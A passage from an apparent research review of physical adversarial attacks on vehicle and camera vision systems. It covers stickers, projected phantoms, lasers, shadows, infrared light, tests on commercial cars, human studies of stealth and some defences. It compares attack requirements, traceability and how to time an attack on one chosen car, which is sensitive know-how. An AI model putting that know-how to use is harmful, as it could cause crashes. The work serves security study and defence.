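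In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics company, describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They did not name the car they tested. Because they had no access to its software, they designed altered speed-limit signs using their own classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the car's system.

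They expected fewer than 5 per cent of the signs to fool the car. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked was impractical, so they filtered the designs first:

1. They computed about 1,500 altered signs, using expectation over transformation. They mostly kept the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage.
2. They showed the signs on a television and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles.
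3. A second classifier, which they had not used in the design, labelled the photographs. They kept about 100 signs that it misread from more than 90 per cent of positions, counting only positions from which it read the clean sign correctly.
4. They picked a final set by hand and printed it at full size.

The second classifier stood in for the car, whose own system worked only while the car was moving.

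The team then drove laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour, over several hours of changing daylight. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

This is good evidence that an invasive attack can fool a commercial product at ordinary speeds. But the 40 per cent is a share of the signs that survived the filtering, not of all 1,500 designs. Morgulis and colleagues also used an unusual definition of success. They counted a sign as successful if the system gave the speed they had chosen, or if it froze for about a minute, which they hadn't expected. They counted no reaction to the sign as a failure, though a study of hiding attacks would have counted it as a success.

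### Projected people and half-second stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with what they call phantoms, which are flat images of a person, car or sign shown by a projector or on a screen. The systems were the autopilot of a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver.

A perturbed stop sign is a real sign that the network mislabels. A phantom pedestrian, by contrast, is a recognisable picture of a pedestrian, and the network labels it "person", as it was trained to. The error is in treating the picture as someone standing in the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which projects fake lane lines onto a track, describes phantoms as exploiting "the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities".

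A phantom is a clear picture of something, such as a person, so the attacker doesn't need to optimise a pattern or know anything about the classifier. A network that resisted every perturbation would still detect the pictured person. Because there is no target object to touch, a phantom is best classed as an added object, like the printed patch beside a target, except that it can consist entirely of light.

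For the pedestrian test, the team projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles an hour. The car braked on its own, but only slowed to 14.

The team also measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They put a screen two metres in front of the Tesla and showed stop signs on it for durations from one video frame to one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

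In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) hid a stop sign in half a second of a McDonald's advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to simulate a hacked billboard. The Tesla stopped in the road with its autopilot engaged. The Mobileye system issued false notifications in similar tests.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have measured any depth in a projected figure. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and treats an object as real even if only the camera detects it. Such a policy makes sense when the radar misses a real pedestrian, but it removes the protection a second sensor might have given against phantoms. The driving demonstrations involved one model of car and give no failure rate, so they show that the attack can work but not how often.

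*bAdvertisement* (2022) extended the phantom attack to printed advertisements. The attacker breaks into a computer network and adds a road sign to an advertisement before it goes to the printer. This is closer to an adversarial example, because the camera system detects a sign that a driver wouldn't notice.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest product test described here, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four are among five named models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but they don't reveal which result belongs to which car.

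Wang and colleagues chose three sticker attacks that had transferred between research networks in physical tests. The first was the 2018 method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the study abbreviates the other two as SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had published code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. On research networks, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and SIB did better (84.5 per cent against the original's 60.5).

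The researchers designed each attack on two networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried to hide two signs, a stop sign and a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Three attacks, two networks and five pairings of car and sign made 30 test combinations, each run three times.

| Car and sign | Combinations tried | Combinations that hid the sign |
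|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 2 |

Each of the two successful combinations worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent, but their rates predicted the results on the cars poorly. The method of Eykholt and colleagues had the lowest published rate, 18.9 per cent, yet one version of it fooled Car 2 in every run. FTE had the highest, 89.8 per cent, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed in all 30 runs.

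All of these sticker attacks were invasive. The tests did not include projected patterns, lasers, shadows, camera attacks or fake signs, so the measurement is evidence about only one family of attack and one goal.

Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, and three failures with one as high as 63 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because all three runs of every combination ended the same way. This argument has some merit, since if many of the attacks worked half the time, some would have succeeded once or twice out of three. But three identical results can't confirm a rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, though Wang and colleagues come close to claiming that they do.

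The cars also drove at only 5 miles an hour, the speed limit on the rooftop car park where the tests took place. They started about 50 metres from the sign, a distance they would cover in 22 seconds at that speed and 4.5 seconds at 25 miles an hour. The slow approach gave the cars far more frames in which to find the sign, so hiding it may have been harder than in normal driving.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure uses the total sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. It also assumes that a brand's other models use the same system, so it is safer to apply the results only to the four cars tested.

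These results differ less than they seem to from the 40 per cent reported by Morgulis and colleagues, who filtered 1,500 designs and tried the best on one car. Wang and colleagues took a few designs to four cars. Two of six designs worked on Car 2's stop-sign display, the only function that proved vulnerable. An attacker who owns the same car model as the victim and can try dozens of signs on it has a fair chance of finding one that works, but a single altered sign will probably fail to fool most passing cars.

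### How cars remember a sign

While looking for the cause of the low rates, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars kept a sign in memory after it was removed. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory every time, even after a minute. Car 2 displayed the stop sign until the car had passed the sign's location. The speed limits appeared on the display only as the car passed the sign, which is when a new limit starts to apply. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. Wang and colleagues use the term "spatial memorization" for the cars' longer memory, which ends at a place instead of after a certain time.

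When a car stores the signs it recognises, hiding a stop sign becomes harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise the sign. It is easier to make the car detect a fake sign, since the attack has to succeed only once and the car then keeps the error until it has driven past.

But spatial memorization can't fully explain the test results. All six attacks failed on Car 1 even though it showed no memorization, and the only car fooled, Car 2, did show it. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to unfamiliar networks.

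### From frames to a whole drive

A worked example shows how much memory can matter. Suppose a car takes 50 frames while approaching a sign, and a single detection is enough to store it. A hiding attack works in 95 per cent of frames, and a spoofing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, works in 5 per cent. If the frames are independent, the hiding attack survives the whole approach with probability

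$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

and the spoofing attack succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

The attack that looked almost perfect frame by frame succeeds on only 8 per cent of drives, compared with 92 per cent for the attack that looked useless by the same measure.

Consecutive frames look alike, though, so the next table is calculated by assuming that frames come in blocks and that every frame in a block has the same outcome.

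| Frames in the approach | Hiding succeeds | Spoofing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent frames | 8% | 92% |
| 10 blocks of 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 blocks of 10 | 77% | 23% |
| One block of 50 | 95% | 5% |

Correlation of this kind helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign, but hinders one who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. The effect is reversed if the attack fails at the same distance on every drive. For example, a sticker that always fails between 10 and 12 metres may still hide the sign in 95 per cent of frames, but the car will detect the sign on every drive.

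The result also depends on how easily the car stores a sign. Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system, starts tracking an object only after detecting it in three consecutive frames. If detection in each frame were independent of the others, that rule would cut the spoofing attack's chance of success from 92 to about 0.6 per cent and raise the hiding attack's to over 99 per cent.

Wang and colleagues built memory into two measures of success, one for hiding a sign (SysHA) and one for making a fake sign appear (SysAA):

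$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{\text{HA}}\big)^{m/n}\qquad\text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{\text{AA}}\big)^{m/n}\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

The approach to the sign is divided into $n$ stretches, and $f^{\,i}$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The car can detect the clean sign from distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, so it has $m$ chances to store one.

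Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to fool the detector YOLOv2. Against it, the stickers hid the sign in 41.8, 10.0, 23.8, 65.4, 99.9 and 100 per cent of frames across six 5-metre stretches, from nearest to furthest, an average of 56.8 per cent. A car that travels at 10 metres a second and needs half a second to store a sign has six opportunities over the 30 metres, so the exponent is 1 and the attack's success rate is the product of the six rates, 0.65 per cent. If the car needs a full second, the exponent is one half and the success rate is 8 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged over several speeds and storage times and arrived at 6.6 per cent.

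| Hiding attack, white-box | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When they tested the same attacks on six other research networks, the average fell from 39.1 per cent of frames to a SysHA of 12.6 per cent. Spoofing scores rose instead. On the new measures, the spoofing version of SIB scored 87.6 per cent in white-box tests and 64.2 per cent in transfer tests, while its hiding version scored 45.1 and 12.4 per cent.

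These figures are calculated from research networks rather than measured on cars, and they rest on two questionable assumptions. The formulas treat the opportunities as independent, an assumption that can change the answer enormously, as the table of blocks shows. They also need a value for $t$, and the parked-car test showed only that one second is enough. Still, the direction of the effect is convincing for cars that keep a sign after a brief detection, and it fits the high success rate that Ma and colleagues reported for DiffSign's fake signs on commercial cars.

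For attacks that swap one label for another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the system's memory. If it does, the last reading before the car reaches a speed-limit sign determines the result. The rotating infrared display that Kühr and colleagues tested would then have little effect on such a sign, because it mostly failed at 5 metres. If the system keeps the first reading, the display could succeed from further away. Wang and colleagues raise this question but leave it to later work.

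### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A sign missing from the dashboard does not necessarily lead to a traffic violation. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a 2023 study partly by the same researchers, examined how detection errors affect the car's movement. The team printed adversarial stop signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often a detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, then fed those rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car tracked the sign, planned its route and controlled its brakes with methods taken from real driving software.

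The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks hid the sign from the detector in 5 to 71 per cent of frames on average, and the car never crossed the stop line.

Distance explains most of this. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. YOLOv3 still detected the sign with SIB stickers in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was already tracking it in time to brake. The highest figure, 71 per cent for YOLOv2, is also partly inflated. The average counts distances beyond 20 metres as successes for the attack, although YOLOv2 couldn't detect even a clean sign that far away. Over the four nearer ranges, the average is only about 35 per cent.

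The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks around the car. Earlier designers had practised on all sign sizes equally often, but a car doesn't meet them equally often. The size of a sign in the image is

$$s=\frac{fL}{D}$$

where $L$ is the sign's real size, $D$ its distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera. At constant speed, a sign takes twice as long to grow from 20 to 40 pixels as from 40 to 80, even though the second range is twice as wide. The number of frames at each size is therefore proportional to $1/s^2$, and the new design sampled sizes in that proportion. It also concentrated on the distances that matter, between the point where the detector first finds a clean sign and the point where the car can no longer stop.

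The table shows the share of runs in which the simulated car crossed the stop line, before and after the redesign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The blank cells are conditions the study left out because the car did not reliably stop for a clean sign. The other six average about 72 per cent. The FTE attack became more dangerous as speed rose, because a faster car has to start braking further away, where the sign looks small and is easier to hide.

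Attacks on pedestrian detection needed less improvement. An existing T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs, and the redesign raised that to 82 per cent. The old stop-sign result therefore doesn't show that detector errors are generally harmless.

The simulation has two weaknesses. It dropped detections at random, which made the frames within each range independent. Its tracker also discarded a sign after a run of missed frames, six in one setting taken from Baidu's Apollo software. A car with spatial memorization would keep any sign it had confirmed, even one confirmed from far away, and might stop where the simulated car drove on. The commercial test could have settled this, but it left out the redesigned attack because nobody had shown that the attack transferred.

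Few attacks have been tested even this far. Most of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed relied on recorded data or simulation. *PHANTOM* (2025), for example, uses pictures that depend on perspective and reports 100 per cent success at 7 to 8 metres in a driving simulator. Given the measurement on commercial systems, there is little reason to expect a similar rate in a product.

Evidence is most limited for non-invasive attacks on real signs. Lovisotto and colleagues drove past a sign lit by a projector but analyzed the video with research networks, and Domeke and colleagues tested pulsed light on OpenPilot in a parked car. Neither experiment shows how a moving commercial car would respond to light on a real sign. The phantom tests come closest, since the Tesla changed its speed by itself, but they didn't use a real sign.

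### Evidence of malicious use

All the driving tests on commercial cars took place under controlled conditions, on a closed track, an empty rooftop or a road that the researchers had permission to use. The tests therefore can't show whether anyone has attacked a car on a public road with criminal intent.

The research literature is a poor place to look for such cases. Khan and colleagues searched academic databases for work on attacks against vehicle sensors and kept only peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025. This kind of search finds experiments but not police files, insurance claims or carmakers' incident records. The review cites 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the American road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but it uses them to show that accidents have increased as the vehicles spread, not as a count of attacks.

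Crash records might miss an attack. An investigator can find a sticker on a sign, but a stop sign flashed on a screen for half a second is gone by then, and the driver may report only that the car braked for no reason. Nassi and colleagues list the lack of evidence at the scene among the dangers of phantoms, although a hacked billboard or the car's own cameras might keep a record. It is unclear how often, if ever, people have used these attacks maliciously, and a lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence that none had happened.

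## What each attacker must know, own and do, and who would notice

A high success rate is of little use to an attacker who can't reach the sign, query the classifier or wait until dark. The table compares what ten kinds of attack require. It describes the versions researchers have tested, so an attacker may find easier ones. "Parameters" means white-box access, either to the attacked network or to a similar one from which the attack might transfer. "Scores" means the probabilities the network returns for each query.

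| Attack | Access to the target | Access to the camera | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the camera | Presence during the attack | Line of sight and power | Working light | On and off | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker or paint | One visit | None | Parameters | Little | None | Camera must see it; no power | Any that lights the target | No | The sticker or paint |
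| Clothing | Own body | None | Parameters | Little | The wearer | Camera must see it; no power | Ordinary light | By covering it | The garment |
| 3D-printed object | Attacker builds or swaps it | None | Parameters | Little | None once in place | Camera must see it; no power | Ordinary light | No | The object |
| Projector | None | None, or 6 to 500 photographs | Parameters or scores | Rough position, sometimes colours | Equipment | Clear path to the target; bright projector | Up to about 400 lux on a sign | Yes | None on the target |
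| Laser | None | A photograph from its position | Scores | Position | A person or a mounted pointer | Clear path to the target; little power | Mainly dim | Yes | None on the target |
| Shadow or mirror | None | None | Scores | Rough position | The cardboard or mirror | Path from light source to target; no power in sunlight | One strong source | By moving it | The cardboard or mirror, until removed |
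| Near-infrared source | None if projected, one visit if mounted | None | Scores or labels | That it has no infrared filter | Equipment | Clear path to the target; lamp or LEDs | Cloudy day or darker if projected, dusk to dawn for a rotating display | Yes | None, or the mounted display |
| Timed light at the camera | None | Usually none | Parameters for a chosen label, none to spoil the picture | Exposure and row timing, or that it merges exposures | Equipment | Clear path to the camera or the object it films; LEDs or laser | Mostly dim | Yes | Only in recordings |
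| Sound or electromagnetic interference | None | Close range, usually without contact | None to spoil the picture, more for a chosen error | A frequency that affects it | Equipment | No line of sight; amplifier | Any for radio; sound works best with long exposures | Yes | Only in recordings |
| Lens sticker | None | One visit | Parameters | How the lens blurs a dot | None | No power | Ordinary light | No | The sticker |

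An attacker who doesn't know the network's parameters can sometimes use query access instead. Guesmi and colleagues describe attackers who query the victim's network, train a substitute that behaves like it, and design the attack on the substitute. A pattern that fools the substitute may still fail on the original.

Papers that introduce new attacks often include a table of this kind, and the researchers choose its columns. In the comparison by Domeke and colleagues, rolling-shutter attacks require the attacker to study the particular camera first, and projected patterns have to line up with an object. Only their own pulsed-light attack, FLASH, has a tick in every column, although one tick is qualified. The columns include whether the attack targets merged exposures, but not whether the attacker can choose which wrong label the classifier gives, which FLASH does not allow. Kühr and colleagues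 likewise give only their own rotating infrared display a complete row of ticks.

### One visit or one chosen moment

An attacker needs only one visit to place a sticker, which then acts on every vehicle that passes until someone removes it. However, Fang and colleagues point out that weather or people may destroy opaque stickers before the attack happens.

Suppose 2,000 cars pass a sign each day and a sticker fools 5 per cent of them. That is 100 cars a day, or 3,000 over 30 days, which would suit an attacker who wants general disruption. It is a poor way to harm one particular person, because the victim's car has a one-in-twenty chance of being susceptible and the driver of another affected car may well report the sign. An attacker who tests the sticker on the victim's model of car can improve the odds but will still affect everyone else with that model.

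With a lamp or projector, the attacker can wait for one car and switch the light on only for the few seconds of its approach, so other drivers see an ordinary sign. But the equipment has to be in place, powered and aimed at the sign when that car arrives, and a visible-light projector also needs dim surroundings. A shadow or mirror that uses sunlight needs no electricity, but it gives the attacker less control over the timing.

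The display that Kühr and colleagues built has some advantages of both. The attacker mounts it once, leaves, and switches the LEDs on for a chosen vehicle. However, its motor and power supply have to keep running at the sign, and anyone who finds the device can remove and examine it.

### Attacks described as remote

Kühr and colleagues count their display as remote because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle, even though someone has to mount the display at the sign. All six attacks in their comparison are remote in this sense, so readers can't tell from the term whether the attacker has to visit the sign. It would be clearer to state separately what contact is needed for preparation and for the attack.

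An attack can also avoid contact but still tie the attacker to one place. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack on lane-keeping software, which detects lane markings and is not an image classifier. On private land beside a road, the attacker puts up a canopy with two rectangular holes. Sunlight through the holes leaves two bright stripes in the canopy's shadow on the road, and the software mistakes them for painted lines. In a real-world test, a car fitted with a comma 3X left its lane and hit a barrier.

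The canopy can stand well back from the road. If it points in line with the sun, its shadow has length

$$s=\frac{h}{\tan a}+c$$

where $h$ is the canopy's height above the ground, $c$ is its length and $a$ is the sun's angle above the horizon. A 5-metre canopy at a height of 10 metres casts a 15-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 62-metre shadow at 10 degrees.

The attacker needs land on the correct side of the road but never has to step onto the road itself. The attack works best where the road runs north to south and the property faces east or west. The paper places the attack in a legal grey zone because the attacker doesn't alter the public road. That seems optimistic, since the canopy is built to cause crashes. The attack is easy to trace, because an investigator who noticed the stripes could follow the light back to the canopy and look up who owns the land. Someone who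 painted false lines at night might be much harder to identify.

Sayles and colleagues proposed using a compromised smart bulb, which is closer to a remote attack in the everyday sense because the victim installs the bulb and the attacker needs only a way into its software.

### A stranger and a public road sign

Anyone can usually walk up to a road sign, so an attack that avoids contact gives a stranger little extra access. The tested equipment also had to be near the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues put their projector about two metres away, Zimmer and colleagues put their infrared lamp at the same distance, and Zhong and colleagues simulated cardboard one metre away. An attacker that close could put a sticker on the sign instead.

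Putting on a sticker may take under a minute, while a projector has to stay beside the road until the victim has passed, so a witness has longer to notice the projector than the person applying the sticker. Equipment that works unattended can reduce this risk, but anyone may find or move it.

Avoiding contact is useful when the attacker wants to affect one car or leave the sign clean. Police who photograph the sign an hour after a crash would find a sticker but not a projected pattern. Avoiding contact could also help with a sign on an overhead gantry, which is hard to reach, though projected light weakens quickly with distance. It doesn't help an attacker who wants to mislead passing cars day and night, because the visible-light projector stops working in daylight.

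A stranger can also attack without touching the real sign or using light, for example by displaying one of the fake-sign patterns that Ma and colleagues made with DiffSign. The researchers argue that routine inspections easily find stickers on real signs, but they give no figures for how often anyone inspects signs or what inspectors find. The more convincing advantage is that the attacker can drive or walk away with the pattern. A printed pattern on a van also works in daylight and needs no electricity, but it can't hide a sign that is already there.

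### A person avoiding a camera

A contactless attack gives no extra access to someone who wants to avoid being recognised, because the target is their own body. It matters more whether a person is also watching.

Even a garish shirt may be good enough at an unattended camera, but a guard at a staffed entrance might remember it. A guard could also notice the patterned eyeglass frames used against face recognition, which Wei and colleagues describe as strange and conspicuous. They consider make-up much harder to spot because it suits a face.

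Infrared light can help an attacker at a staffed entrance because the guard can't see it. But a search would still find LEDs on a cap. Fang and colleagues add that the LEDs are hard to position correctly.

A 2021 method changes the lighting around the face instead, using flickering LEDs to create rolling-shutter stripes in the camera's image. Wide stripes can cover the eyes or nose, so the system may not find a face at all. Narrow stripes hide finer details and may cause the system to mistake one person for another. This has an advantage over clothing because the person in front of the camera carries nothing unusual. But someone must first install the lamps or take control of them, which could require more access to the building than walking in wearing a patterned shirt.

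The guard and someone who later checks the recording may also notice different things. When Shen and colleagues lit a face with alternating patterns, people saw only a blend of them, but the camera image was severely distorted, according to Fang and colleagues. An automatic door might accept that image, but anyone reviewing the footage would have good reason to be suspicious.

### An owner presenting an object

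An owner can repaint, cover or rebuild an object at home and photograph it as often as needed. This could matter at automatic checkouts. Wei and colleagues describe adversarial patches that another group designed to attack these systems. In tests on the shopping platforms Taobao and JD, the patches significantly reduced recognition accuracy.

A shopper can bring an altered product to a checkout but can hardly set up a projector there. The shop also chooses the lighting and camera position. Attacking without touching the product therefore gives the shopper no extra access and is much harder.

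Projecting light onto an object could help an attacker if someone will examine the object by hand later. Suppose an insurer asks a customer to photograph a valuable object at home. The customer can darken the room, keep the camera still and take the photographs needed to calibrate a projector. The object would look normal if the insurer later sent someone to inspect it. But the customer might also be able to edit the file or photograph a different object, and both are easier than projection. Projection is therefore useful here only if the insurer's app prevents both.

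### Invisible, natural-looking or unsuspicious

Researchers use "stealthy" for several properties. An infrared pattern is invisible to people at the scene. A shadow is visible but looks natural, so people may ignore it. Graffiti on a stop sign is visible and obviously deliberate, but most passers-by would assume a vandal did it, not someone attacking a classifier.

People may also see the attacker at work and mistake the attack for legitimate work. The lane-detector paper describes an earlier attack in which the attackers would pose as road workers to lay an adversarial patch on a road. They would touch the road in full view, but the disguise would explain their presence.

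The equipment may give away an attack even if the pattern looks natural. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) calls the shadow attack stealthy, which is reasonable if only the shadow is considered. *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) reasonably objects that the attacker has to put cardboard close to the target, where people may become suspicious. It also warns that the patterns projected by Gnanasambandam and colleagues may arouse suspicion. Huang and Ling described the patterns in earlier projector attacks as clearly perceptible.

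### What people noticed in experiments

Papers often call an attack natural or stealthy without testing the claim on people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 physical attacks in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* and found 20 papers that made such a claim. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support it, and only five tested it on people.

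They then recruited 126 people from a university campus to rate pictures of cars from a driving simulator. The 2,688 pictures showed cars whose surfaces had been altered by one of five attacks, ordinary cars, and cars with harmless painted designs. Participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated the picture's naturalness from 1 to 5. Each participant rated 320 pictures, and at least ten people rated each picture.

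The most natural attack averaged 2.77 for naturalness, compared with 3.93 for unaltered cars. A favourable distance, angle and light level raised naturalness by up to 34.73 per cent. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from certain angles and at 10 metres. Researchers who test their attack in only one setting could therefore unintentionally get a flattering result.

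This is good evidence that altered cars look odd, at least in a simulator. It doesn't show whether light is harder to notice than paint, because none of the five attacks used light.

One of the five attacks, from *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), had done much better in its own study. In that study, 130 online participants looked at altered images one at a time and chose whether each was "natural and realistic". They said yes to 80.7 per cent of the camouflaged images and 19.0 per cent of those with a plain adversarial patch. But all three types of image in the study were adversarial, so the 80.7 per cent can't be compared with a score for unaltered images. The benchmark by Li and colleagues did include unaltered images, and in it the same method scored below the most natural attack and well below ordinary cars. The two studies also used different pictures and questions, so the lower score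 doesn't prove the first result wrong.

Automatic image scores are a poor substitute for human ratings of how natural an image looks. Li and colleagues compared several scores with their human ratings, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity, and about 0.1 for LPIPS, which compares images using features from a neural network. On 504 real-world photographs, it fell to 0.36 for SSIM and −0.27 for LPIPS, so LPIPS tended to give better scores to images that people found less natural. This weakens the claim by Ji and colleagues that their edge patches are highly stealthy, which they support with four automatic measures of structure, features, gradients and pixel values.

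Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether pictures of adversarial signs were likely to appear in daily life. For DiffSign, 41 per cent answered yes, well above the 12 to 18 per cent for three earlier attacks but still a minority. A version of an earlier attack that included the word "STOP" did best, at 63 per cent, probably because it looked like a real stop sign. The question measures whether a picture seems plausible when someone studies it, not whether a driver would notice it.

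Three studies of driver assistance came closer to that situation because people in them reacted to a road scene, though none involved a sign classifier.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested a road patch that makes a car leave its lane. The researchers digitally added the patch to real driving footage and asked 100 online participants when they would take over driving, without telling them the study was about an attack. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25 per cent chose to take over before the patch began to affect the car. The researchers note that digitally inserted patches may look less natural than real ones, so real patches might alarm even fewer people.

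The lane-detector researchers showed simulated drives to 60 people who didn't know the purpose of the study, and report that 83.6 per cent failed to notice the stripes of sunlight. (That isn't a whole number of people out of 60, so the figure may count viewings instead.)

Most participants failed to react to either the road patch, which is invasive, or the sunlight, which is not. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a person may notice an odd patch and see no reason to take over. Still, they give little support to the idea that avoiding contact makes an attack hard to notice. It probably matters more that both patterns resemble things drivers often see on roads, such as dirt and sunlight.

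Whether people notice a patch can depend heavily on what a study asks them to do. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that 80 per cent of participants said they would take over driving when shown a picture of a physical patch from earlier work. The study had asked them to watch for abnormal scenes that would make them take control, whereas the road-patch study avoided any mention of security. People find strange patterns much more easily when they are looking for them, as a road inspector would be but a driver in traffic usually isn't.

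None of these studies tested the claim directly by showing the same observers both a sign with stickers and a sign lit by a projector or laser.

### How surveys rate stealth

Surveys can't settle the question either, because they disagree even about individual attacks. Wei and colleagues rate each category of attack for stealth with stars, while Kühr and colleagues use a tick or a cross. Fang and colleagues mark individual optical attacks as imperceptible or not, and comment on stickers in their text.

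| Attack | Wei and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Kühr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | 3 stars | Not stealthy enough | Not stealthy |
| Projector (Lovisotto and colleagues) | 4 stars | Perceptible | Not stealthy |
| Projector (Gnanasambandam and colleagues) | 4 stars | Imperceptible | Not rated |
| Laser beam (Duan and colleagues) | 4 stars | Perceptible | Not stealthy |
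| Shadow (Zhong and colleagues) | 4 stars | Perceptible | Not rated |
| Coloured LED stripes (Sayles and colleagues) | 4 stars | Imperceptible | Not rated |
| Dotted lens sticker | 3 stars | Perceptible | Not rated |

Wei and colleagues' star ratings for stealth depend partly on how they group the attacks. A projected image and a shadow both get four stars because they class both as light. Clothing and make-up also get four, so the ratings don't favour non-invasive attacks in general. The lowest rating, one star, goes to a board of small bulbs that shows up on thermal cameras. They justify the ratings with brief descriptions rather than measurements. For example, they call clothing stealthy because people wear it.

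Fang and colleagues' perceptibility marks are hard to interpret. They say people selectively ignore shadows, so a shadow could reasonably be both perceptible and hard to recognise as an attack. But they also mark the infrared face attack as perceptible, although they describe its light as invisible to the human eye. The mark may refer to what appears in the camera image, but they mark Shen and colleagues' alternating patterns as imperceptible even though these badly distort the image.

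Kühr and colleagues are the most consistent of the three because they rate only the infrared attacks as stealthy, and these are the only attacks in their comparison that use light a driver can't see. But someone standing at the sign could still notice the equipment, which their rating barely accounts for.

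## Tests of defences

Each defence relies on an assumption about the attack, for example that it covers only a small part of the picture or that it uses infrared light. Attackers who know about the defence can try to break that assumption, so a demanding test lets them redesign the attack with the defence in place. Researchers call this adaptive testing. Most of the experiments below instead used attacks designed without the defence in place.

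| Defence | Assumption | Attacks tried | Attacker adapted? | Possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking parts of the picture | One patch, up to a chosen size | Every such patch, by proof | Yes | Compact changes only |
| Flagging a suspicious region | The pattern is compact | Projected light | No | Mainly stickers and patches |
| Random resizing | The pattern needs exact pixel positions | Projected light | In effect, yes | Fragile patterns of either family |
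| Training on altered images | The attack resembles the training | Projected light | No | Perhaps both families |
| Infrared filter | The light is infrared | Rotating infrared display | No | Infrared only |
| Colour check | Infrared leaves a tint | Rotating infrared display | No | Infrared only |
| Rejecting an exposure | One exposure disagrees with the rest | Simulated pulsed light | No | Pulsed light only |
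| Defensive lighting | The defender's light is stronger | None, only proposed | – | Projectors, shadows, pulsed light |
| Other sensors | They don't share the camera's error | Simulated false pedestrian | Yes | Missed or invented objects, in both families |

### Masks and small patches

*PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that blanks out parts of the picture and checks whether the label changes. The defence assumes the attacker can alter only one compact patch, up to a size the defender has to estimate. The patch can be anywhere and contain any pattern, and the attacker may know everything about the classifier and the defence.

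The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one of them will completely hide any patch of the permitted size. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and the patch is at most 32 pixels wide, about 2 per cent of the picture's area. A grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide, is enough. The program then works as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn and records the classifier's label.
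2. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture with a minority label and adds every mask in the set to it as a second mask.
4. If one of these pictures keeps its label under every second mask, the program outputs that label.
5. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label from the first round.

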